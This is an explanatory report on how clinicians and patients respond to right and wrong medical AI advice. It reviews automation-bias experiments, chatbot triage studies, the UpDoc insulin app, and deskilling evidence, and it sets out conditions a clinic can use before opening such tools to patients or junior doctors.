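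Physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and labeling the advice as AI-generated made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but this did not show in their diagnoses. The experiment therefore supports the objection, but it doesn't prove that the two labels have identical effects. Among the physicians who were not radiologists, the difference was fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.081).

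Research on advice in general is divided. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites work suggesting that people tolerate machine error less than human error, and other work suggesting that they rely on machines more.

A hospital still needs someone to stop a wrong insulin dose recommended by software, even if a consultant's mistaken advice would have misled the junior doctor just as easily. But Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians typically ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, while software may show its answer before they have formed a view.

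In the same experiment, expertise did not protect against wrong advice, judging by how much accuracy differed between right and wrong advice. The 138 radiologists were about 40% more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice. The 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them, were about 38% more accurate.

The radiologists compare better in the individual results. Of the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis in both of the cases with inaccurate advice, compared with 42% of the other physicians. Some of them would have been wrong without any advice, but the experiment did not test physicians without advice, so how many is unknown. More experienced radiologists were more accurate overall, but years of experience did not predict which physicians were susceptible to wrong advice.

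### Radiologists at three levels of experience

The best-known figures on seniority come from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. The researchers had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

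| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated an average of between two and three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and very experienced radiologists between five and six. The drop in accuracy from right to wrong suggestions was about 60% as large for the very experienced group as for the inexperienced group.

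The moderately experienced radiologists did only slightly better than the inexperienced ones. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. A hospital that appoints reviewers with a few years in the specialty shouldn't count on them to do as well as the very experienced group.

Experience made a clearer difference when the false suggestion was too high on the scale, an error that can lead to unnecessary tests. On the researchers' measure of this upward bias, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2.

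The abstract reports no unaided readings of the same mammograms. Radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 even without AI, so wrong advice may not explain all of the gaps in the table. Sánchez describes a smaller eye-tracking study that included an unaided comparison, with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These were omission errors, which occurred without a false suggestion from the AI.

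### Primary care doctors and medical students

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested a much larger group both with and without AI advice. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden, who decided whether each ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. Participants then saw the same images in a new order with invented AI probabilities, which pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 images and the wrong one for three.

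| Clinical experience | AI right: accuracy alone, then with AI | AI wrong: accuracy alone, then with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69%, then 83% | 35%, then 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64%, then 81% | 40%, then 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67%, then 83% | 42%, then 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71%, then 87% | 56%, then 36% |

The most experienced doctors were the most accurate in every column. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 20 points, more than any other group's, but they also had more right answers to lose. They lost about a third of their starting accuracy, while the students lost half.

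Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians. They divided the number of right answers that people gave up after wrong advice by the number they kept, and treated only a ratio above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. The ratio was 1.2 (174 to 148) across all participants and 0.9 for the most experienced group. But a ratio of 0.9 means that wrong advice still led these physicians to give up 47% of their right answers, compared with 58% for students, whose ratio was 1.4.

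Participants also abandoned 9% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them, so people were somewhat inconsistent between the two viewings and the advice did not cause every change of answer. The three images with wrong advice were also harder. Unaided, participants were right 41% of the time on those images and 67% of the time on the others. People who are already unsure may be easier to mislead, and three images are too few to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the particular ears shown.

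On the images with wrong advice, participants' accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, but their average confidence rating stayed at 3.2 out of 6. A reviewer who looks closely only at cases where a junior doctor feels unsure would therefore miss many of these errors.

### Clinicians assessing children for autism

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report the largest difference by experience. They tested software that marks the sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis. Of the 21 clinicians, 11 had completed their medical training and 10 were trainees. Each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

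When the software was wrong, trainees were right in 0 of 4 decisions and fully trained clinicians in 4 of 6 (67%). If the four right answers had fallen at random among those ten decisions, the trained clinicians would have had all four about 7% of the time.

In one of the two cases with wrong advice, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, which should have made the software's suggestion of "no autism" easy to reject. Only two of the six clinicians who saw that suggestion got the case right, compared with three of six who worked without the software. This anecdote suggests that people can overlook contrary evidence, but it can't support an estimate for either group.

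The autism results agree with those of the mammography and eardrum experiments, which are better evidence. Those two experiments indicate that experience reduces the effect of wrong advice but leaves most of it. In the mammography experiment, about 60% of the gap remained in the most senior group. In the eardrum experiment, the most experienced doctors still gave up right answers about 80% as often as medical students did.

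### Who gains and who loses

People who change their minds easily should gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found this pattern among non-experts doing a task about art. Those who lost the least accuracy to misleading advice tended to be less accurate when the advice was right (correlation −0.61).

Professionals doing a dermatology task in the same research changed their minds less. Misleading advice lowered their accuracy by 7 points, compared with 17 points in the art task. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time on average. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison of the two groups.

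If experience makes people less responsive to advice in general, senior clinicians should also benefit less from right advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to follow incorrect advice. The fully trained clinicians in the autism study fit this pattern too. They were right in 9 of 16 decisions when the software was right, and in 15 of 22 when they worked without it, though these numbers are also small.

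The eardrum experiment doesn't fit this pattern. Right advice raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points in all four groups, and wrong advice lowered it by 15 to 20. Doctors with up to five years of experience gained the most, while those with 11 years or more lost the most. Students gained the least and lost the second most. So the evidence that those who gain more from right advice also lose more from wrong advice is stronger for individuals than for levels of seniority.

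Other experiments measure only how doctors respond to correct advice. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 emergency department doctors in Turkey chest X-rays, some of which had subtle signs of a collapsed lung. At first the doctors suspected the condition in 54.8% of the subtle cases. After they saw the AI's markings, the share they had either suspected at first or would now send for a CT scan rose to 85.0%. General practitioners, residents and specialists all responded to the AI. But the researchers included only images on which the AI was right, so a doctor who followed it blindly would have scored well.

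A tool can also raise average accuracy substantially and still cause frequent harm. In the eardrum experiment as a whole, right advice raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by 16 points. With effects of that size, a tool would raise average accuracy if it were right more than half the time. The fictitious AI was right on 86% of images, and overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. Because one missed emergency can outweigh many small corrections, a hospital would still need to know how the remaining errors affect patients.

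### From planted errors to clinical practice

These experiments used far more wrong advice than a hospital would accept. The advice was wrong for half of the vignettes given to one group in the Pakistan trial, 30% of the test mammograms and 14% of the eardrum images. Researchers plant errors because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to see enough of them. The total harm in an experiment is therefore a poor estimate of the total harm in a clinic.

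The rate at which clinicians accept wrong advice may also be higher or lower in practice than in the experiments. Clinicians who see frequent errors may become suspicious and start checking, while complacency is more likely with a system that is nearly always right. Wrong advice may therefore be rarer in practice than in the experiments, but clinicians may accept it more readily.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without an AI system. The system made natural errors in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and a pathologist adopted the error in 12 of those 120 (10%). Chanda and colleagues found a higher rate, a third, for CORA's natural errors, but they counted only cases in which the physician had started with the right answer, so the two rates are not directly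 comparable.

Planted errors may also differ in kind from real ones. According to MedPath, the errors in the Pakistan trial were meant to be subtle, but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. A real system may make more obvious mistakes, or ones that nobody could spot from the information on the screen.

Vignettes leave out many of the safeguards and some of the risks of real care. The physicians in these experiments could not examine the patient again or wait for another test result. They also had no other patients waiting, and their mistakes harmed nobody.

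There is little evidence from real consultations. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers checked whether physicians copied a chatbot's assessments into their own clinical notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is some evidence against wholesale copying. But if the chatbot was usually right, the effect of physicians following its few errors would hardly show in a comparison of all the notes. To measure automation bias, the researchers would have had to identify the consultations in which the chatbot was wrong and check whether the physicians followed its advice.

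## When patients may start the system

*What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI self-diagnosis, points out that most patients have few independent grounds for checking a recommendation. Even the medical students in the experiments on wrong advice had some training to check it against. A clinic that lets patients start a system therefore needs another way to catch the system's errors.

### Four levels of access

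A clinic can give patients:

- no access to the system
- general information only, such as what a drug does or what to ask at an appointment
- advice within a standing protocol
- individual advice that a clinician reviews before the patient sees it

Refusing patients access makes most sense when a wrong answer could do serious harm before anyone noticed, or when the clinic has nobody to take over a case. But a patient who is refused can put the same question to a consumer chatbot, where the clinic has set no limits and sees no record. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that over 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health.

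Patients also have a claim to consult AI themselves, since adults can already look up their symptoms, ask a relative or get a second opinion without a doctor's permission. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, users value chatbots because they are easy to reach and fit their explanations to the details a person gives. This freedom to seek advice doesn't oblige a clinic to supply a tool that recommends doses, but it is a good reason not to dismiss patients who arrive with an AI's answer. Patients may also prefer to avoid AI, and AHRQ recommends telling them when it is part of their care and giving them a choice.

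General information can help patients without telling them what to do. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults one of three chatbots to prepare for a medical appointment. Two followed structured steps, and the third had minimal instructions. People who used the structured chatbots were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated all three similarly high for safety. But every group had a chatbot, and participants were surveyed right after the conversation, so the study can't show whether the appointments went better.

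The case for a standing protocol depends on what care patients would get without one. *Insights into the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Mobile Insulin Titration Application* describes the usual way of adjusting insulin: patients work out their own dose changes on a paper worksheet, and follow-up is unpredictable. Some wait up to three to six months for an adjustment. Software that applies the same rules every day does the arithmetic for the patient, while the clinician still decides the rules.

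Prior review suits questions that can wait and are too individual for a protocol. The system can interview the patient at any hour but withholds its advice until a clinician approves it, as Google's experimental g-AMIE does. The clinic has to pay for the reviewer's time, and the patient has to wait. Someone who reports crushing chest pain can't wait, so even this system needs a fixed emergency instruction that it gives immediately.

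One patient may need several of these arrangements. A woman on insulin could ask what basal insulin is and get general information, or ask for tonight's dose and get it under her protocol. If she asked whether to change to another insulin, a clinician would review the answer before she received it.

### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people without medical expertise use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios and asked them to imagine falling ill at home. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios,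 and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. Controls could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the NHS website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
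|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Controls | Under half, but with odds 1.76 times those of people using a model | No significant difference from people using a model |

People who used a model identified relevant conditions less often than people who did not. Much of the models' knowledge did not reach participants' answers. When talking with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, which suggests that they lacked some of the facts. Participants then named a relevant condition in about a third of cases, so roughly half of those who had seen one left it out of their answer.

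The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) blames the risk on the models' inaccurate and inconsistent information. In the transcripts, for example, two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. But judging by the figures, the exchange between person and model is at least as much to blame.

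The scoring probably exaggerates the gap in naming conditions. One match counted as a correct answer, which favors long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was much smaller for choosing the level of care, which matters more for safety. Even a patient who followed the model's own answer would have chosen the wrong level of care more than 40% of the time.

Bean and colleagues ran the experiment between August and October 2024, with participants who weren't ill and models that are now several generations old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the experiment is a reason to test them with people before assuming that patients benefit. When the researchers replaced the participants with an AI model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results on each scenario didn't predict which scenarios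 real people would find hard.

### How patient-started advice goes wrong

Patients leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never added more symptoms. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 6 of 15 users worried that they would omit something important. Some copied the order of questions their doctor usually asks.

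A system can ask those questions itself. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots normally do, and the other four interviewed the user before suggesting diagnoses. The researchers counted a version as accurate when its list of five possible diagnoses included the one the user later reported from a clinician. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. Accuracy was 77.5% for those that asked standard medical history questions and 72.1% for those that chose their own, but the difference was not significant.

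This is good evidence for making the system ask questions first, but it has limits. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and the researchers could not verify those diagnoses. The study also measured the chatbot's list, not what people did after reading it. It therefore addresses the first loss in the Oxford experiment, when facts fail to reach the model, but not the second.

A patient can give the system every relevant fact and still ask the wrong question. Several Oxford participants asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss. A patient with diabetes who has a high morning glucose reading might ask how much to raise her insulin. If she forgot last night's dose, she may not need an increase, and a system that only answers her question will recommend too much.

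Patients also have trouble recognising a wrong answer. In the Oxford experiment, 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in participants' final answers, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated answers from several models favourably and hardly distinguished between them. Five physicians also rated the answers, and laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that clear writing is a poor guide to accuracy.

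Some people do check a chatbot's answers, such as one Oxford participant who held back information to test the model with it later. But *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey in which only 12 of 63 people who used chatbots for health information cross-checked it, while 30 followed the advice.

The most dangerous error is to tell a patient that an emergency can wait. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product with 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the product advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Of those errors, 28 concerned a single asthma scenario and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The product made no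 such error in 128 responses to a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke.

The researchers also added remarks from family or friends who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the share of responses with a changed urgency recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%, though most of the changed recommendations were still clinically acceptable. A patient who mentions that her husband thinks her symptoms are nothing serious may therefore get a different answer.

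Pulse, a British medical magazine, reported OpenAI's objection that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The objection is partly valid, because the researchers made the product choose one of four urgency levels. In an ordinary conversation, it could have asked a question or told the patient which changes should send them to hospital. The 52% failure rate is therefore probably too high for ordinary use, and it comes from only two conditions. On the other hand, real patients describe their symptoms less completely than the test cases did.

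A clinic that opens a chatbot to patients is more likely to see extra appointments than extra emergency visits. In the same test, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 65% of responses to cases that patients could have managed at home, but it mostly suggested a routine appointment and never the emergency department. Bean and colleagues likewise found no significant evidence that people with a model chose more urgent care than controls. However, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a pilot with ten cases, found that two chatbots sometimes recommended more urgent care than necessary.

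A conversation can move from information to instruction. A patient may ask what a fasting glucose of 190 means, then whether that is too high for her, then whether to take more insulin tonight. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that consumer products serve as triage tools for millions of people even when they carry disclaimers. The line between information and instruction is unclear even in hospital products. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a chatbot in a Sichuan hospital's booking system that provides "general medical information" but also analyses the patient's concerns.

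### How UpDoc divides the work

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, is a prescription phone app that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician uses a web portal to set the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting doses and the blood sugar target. The clinician also sets instructions for low or high blood sugar and related symptoms.

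The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice, text or manual entry, or a connected meter sends the readings. The app then tells the patient what to inject. In effect, the patient can ask only how much insulin to take now under their plan, which leaves little room to word the question badly or drift from it.

UpDoc's cloud software calculates the dose from the clinician's settings. The law firm Steptoe writes that a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm determines the dose, and that UpDoc markets the app as the first FDA-cleared software with patient-facing language models. The FDA's documents never mention a language model, but the agency's summary is consistent with Steptoe's account. It requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic after any update, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

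If a patient says "one-fifteen" and the app records 150, the fixed algorithm will apply the clinician's rule to the wrong number. UpDoc's maker had patients and clinicians try the app, and the FDA accepted that they could perform the critical tasks safely. The published documents give no error rate for spoken readings.

According to the manufacturer's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, a dose can by default rise or fall by no more than 20% at a time, so a dose of 20 units can rise to at most 24. Depending on the insulin, the clinician can allow increases every 3 to 10 days. Four consecutive increases of 20% would take the dose from 20 to about 41 units, in less than two weeks at the shortest interval. The clinician's maximum dose is therefore an important safeguard. The summary does not list kidney function among the inputs, so the clinician has to allow for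 it in the plan and revise the plan if kidney function worsens.

Several events interrupt the normal dosing:

- If the patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the app may change the dose, or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention.
- If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app always locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.
- If blood glucose is too low or too high, the app follows the plan and may tell the patient to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or get immediate care.
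- If the app lowers the dose repeatedly, it triggers a review by the clinician.

Only the last of these clearly brings in a clinician without the patient's help. In the others, the patient has to report the problem and then act on the instruction. Locking the app for any unfamiliar symptom is cautious and should prevent some false reassurance, but it will also send some patients to a doctor for a sore throat. A patient whose app is locked still has to decide whether to inject that evening, so the clinic should tell patients in advance what dose to take if the app locks.

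The FDA also approved a plan that lets UpDoc make certain changes without a new clearance, including raising the highest dose clinicians can configure and changing the definitions of symptoms the app recognises. UpDoc must notify users of these changes, and a clinic should have someone read the notices, since a new symptom definition could change when the app locks.

### What the Stanford trial adds

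According to the manufacturer's summary, "No clinical testing was performed" for UpDoc. The FDA cleared the app based on its substantial equivalence to d-Nav, an older insulin dosing system, and on tests of its software, cybersecurity and usability. The Stanford smart speaker, which divided the work in much the same way, was tested with patients in a randomised trial.

Nayak and colleagues found that after eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients with the speaker had reached their blood sugar goal, compared with 4 of 16 in usual care. Average fasting glucose fell by 46 mg/dL in the speaker group and rose by 23 mg/dL in usual care. The speaker group took 83% of their insulin as directed and the usual-care group took 50%, although some usual-care patients may have taken insulin without recording it. The rise in glucose in usual care also makes the speaker's advantage look larger than it might be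 in a clinic with better follow-up.

The patients were unusually diligent, recording data on 50 of 56 days on average. The researchers screened 330 people and enrolled 32, all English speakers who could use the device at home without help. No patient had severe low blood sugar, but only 16 people used the speaker, so the true rate over eight weeks could be as high as 17%.

For UpDoc, the trial supports the idea that patients can safely start frequent dose changes within a clinician's rules. It didn't test UpDoc's conversation, because the speaker followed a scripted, rule-based exchange. It also covered only once-daily basal insulin, whereas UpDoc can manage mealtime and premixed insulins too. With mealtime doses, patients have more chances each day to misreport something, and a mistaken dose of fast-acting insulin takes effect sooner.

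Software that learns each patient's needs may not work better than software with fixed rules. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes an adaptive calculator for type 1 diabetes that controlled blood sugar no better than an ordinary one. Users accepted 78.7% of the adaptive calculator's mealtime recommendations and 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's.

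### Conditions for opening a tool to patients

A clinic can check a patient-started tool against the following conditions, before launch and while patients are using it.

| Condition | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| The tool has a defined task and hands over any question outside it | Conversations that start with general information end with a dose or a decision about where to seek care |
| The tool asks for the facts it needs before it advises | Patients get a diagnosis or a dose after one short message |
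| A named clinician sets each patient's limits and revises them when the patient's health changes | Nobody knows who set the maximum dose, or the plan is older than the latest kidney test |
| The tool stops for listed symptoms and readings, and the patient knows what to do in the meantime | Patients with a locked app guess their next dose |
| Someone qualified is available for escalated cases whenever the tool gives advice | Evening messages wait until the clinic opens |
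| People like the intended patients have tested the current version | The evidence consists of exam scores, simulated patients or a different product |
| Patients know that they are using AI and can get care without it | Patients who decline wait months for a dose change |

UpDoc's design largely meets the first two conditions and provides the means to meet the next two. The clinic has to supply the staff and the alternative route to care. UpDoc has had usability studies with patients but no clinical trial, so a clinic that adopts it should start with a small group of patients and follow their blood sugar closely.

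The clinic should also look into long periods without escalations. The patients may be well, or they may have stopped reporting symptoms because they learned that doing so locks the app. Staff can find out by phoning a few of them and asking how they have felt.

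## When junior clinicians may start the system

Junior doctors can check a recommendation better than most patients, but they follow wrong advice somewhat more often than senior doctors. They are also still learning, so a hospital has to consider how the system affects their training as well as the patient being treated.

A hospital can choose among four rules for juniors, and can apply different rules to different decisions:

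- free use, in which the junior starts the system and acts on its output alone
- use followed by a mandatory discussion with a senior
- use only after the junior has recorded their own plan
- no use for specified decisions

If the hospital requires a discussion, it has to state whether the discussion takes place before the junior clinician acts or the next morning, when it serves mainly as teaching.

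### Nights, emergencies and scarce seniors

The case for free use is strongest at night, when a junior covering several wards may have nobody nearby to ask. Quick advice is useful then if the system is usually right. Mandatory discussion depends on a phone call that juniors are often reluctant to make. Fulcher (2026), in *Clinicians wouldn't 'just try' an experimental drug*, recalls a first night on call as a newly qualified pharmacist. At 1 a.m. an intensive care registrar, a doctor in specialist training, phoned with an urgent question about treatment and dosing because the registrar didn't want to wake the consultant.

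A junior can record a plan at night without waking anyone. The junior writes "stay at 20 units, recheck glucose at 6 a.m." and then opens the tool. Guidance for medical students reported by the AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, also recommends thinking for yourself before checking AI. Even if writing the plan first didn't improve accuracy, the senior could see the next morning whether the AI had changed the junior's mind.

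In an emergency there may be no time to write anything, and an automatic alert can fire before the junior has a plan. The hospital can let juniors follow first steps that seniors agreed in advance, such as taking blood cultures and starting an antibiotic, and require them to call for help before doing anything further. This adds little work, because a junior with a rapidly worsening patient should be calling for help anyway. A ban makes more sense for treatments that are hard to reverse, such as clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Hospitals usually reserve that decision for a specialist, and a software recommendation doesn't justify letting a junior make it alone.

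Where seniors are scarce, juniors have more use for the system, but its mistakes are harder to catch. *Postgraduate General Practice Training Under Early Clinical Responsibility*, a review of training for family doctors, finds AI useful for reviewing notes and giving feedback. It argues that AI cannot supervise, because supervision requires contextual judgement and legal accountability. One senior could cover several small hospitals by phone. If that is impossible, the hospital should let juniors use AI only for decisions they would be allowed to make without it.

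### An intensive care simulation

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors would stop dangerous advice and whether they would ask for help. The team put 38 physicians in a simulated intensive care ward with a patient mannequin, a bedside chart, a working monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials.

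For each patient, the physician prescribed hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. They also said whether they wanted a senior's support, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. They then saw an AI recommendation and answered the same questions again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

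The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. There were 152 safe recommendations and 76 unsafe ones, which involved extreme over- or underdosing. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase noradrenaline in a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. Physicians with less than five years of intensive care experience counted as juniors.

| | Juniors | Seniors | All physicians |
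|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the unsafe recommendation | 79% | 83% | 83% |
| Asked for a second opinion | 70% | 28% | 40% before any advice, 57% after unsafe advice, 36% after safe advice |
| Stopped the unsafe recommendation or asked for a second opinion | 94% | 91% | 92% |

According to the paper's abstract, clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations. That figure includes cases in which the physician asked for a second opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. Festor and colleagues assumed that whoever was asked would most likely have rejected it, but no one actually gave a second opinion. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations outright, and 29% of the safe ones. (The rates for juniors and seniors imply about 82% rather than 83%, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

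Juniors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations than seniors did, but they made up for it by asking for help much more often. Only the difference in asking for help was statistically significant.

A junior's request for help protects patients only if a senior is available. Out of 100 unsafe recommendations, juniors would let 6 through if a senior stopped every case they escalated, and 21 if they had nobody to ask. Realistically, seniors would miss some too. If they stopped 83% of the escalated cases, as they did with the unsafe advice they saw themselves, between 8 and 9 of the 100 would get through. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to be the ones who asked for a second opinion, and without a senior they would have to decide alone.

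Asking for help was also unusually easy in the simulation, since the physician only had to say yes to a researcher. A junior who asked for help 70% of the time would phone a senior seven times in a night with ten such decisions. Few juniors would do that, so the combined rate of 94% is probably too optimistic for a night shift, even in a hospital with a consultant on call.

Colleagues at the bedside can also push a junior towards the wrong decision. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the physician out of stopping the treatment. Two of the 38 physicians changed their minds and accepted the unsafe treatment. Both were juniors, or roughly one in nine of the juniors. The numbers are too small for a reliable rate, but a hospital should expect some juniors to give in to this kind of pressure.

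Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. These physicians looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. Many physicians evidently recognised a dangerous dose on sight, which is harder when the error is small.

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have made the stop rates too high. An increase from 20 to 24 units of insulin in a patient with failing kidneys would look far less alarming than the doses in the simulation. The physicians also had no time pressure or other patients waiting. The researchers had told them that nobody had tested the AI prospectively, which may have made them more cautious. But intensive care doctors usually set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the dose, so the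 unfamiliar task may have made errors harder to spot.

The groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the juniors' 79% runs from 65% to 93%, so the experiment doesn't establish how much worse juniors are at stopping unsafe advice. It is better evidence for the researchers' suggestion that juniors should use some tools only if they have access to senior advice.

### Skills that never form and skills that fade

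A junior clinician who handles a case safely with AI may still learn less from it. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) distinguishes deskilling, the loss of a skill a clinician already has, from never-skilling, the failure to develop it. The paper also describes mis-skilling, which *From authoring to editing* defines as unconsciously adopting the AI's errors and biases.

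Never-skilling is the main concern for a new doctor. If software has always calculated the insulin dose, the doctor may never learn to reduce it for a patient with failing kidneys, and so won't notice when the software overlooks the kidney problem. Cottingham (2026) adds that these doctors may also fail to learn when to trust an output and when to verify it. But Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, cautions that there is still no direct causal evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees.

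There is some evidence on deskilling, mostly from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that helps doctors detect polyps. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), compared 795 colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Detection of cancers and advanced adenomas did not fall significantly.

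All 19 doctors in the study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. The result therefore provides little evidence about how juniors learn.

Critics also doubt that AI caused the drop. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. But the later group included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, and this difference makes the drop harder to explain. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggests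 they may have changed their habits instead.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept that something changed but call it "skill reallocation". On this view, doctors who rely on the software to spot polyps pay more attention to other parts of the examination, which is harmful only if the hospital lets their unaided skill lapse. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should now test the effect.

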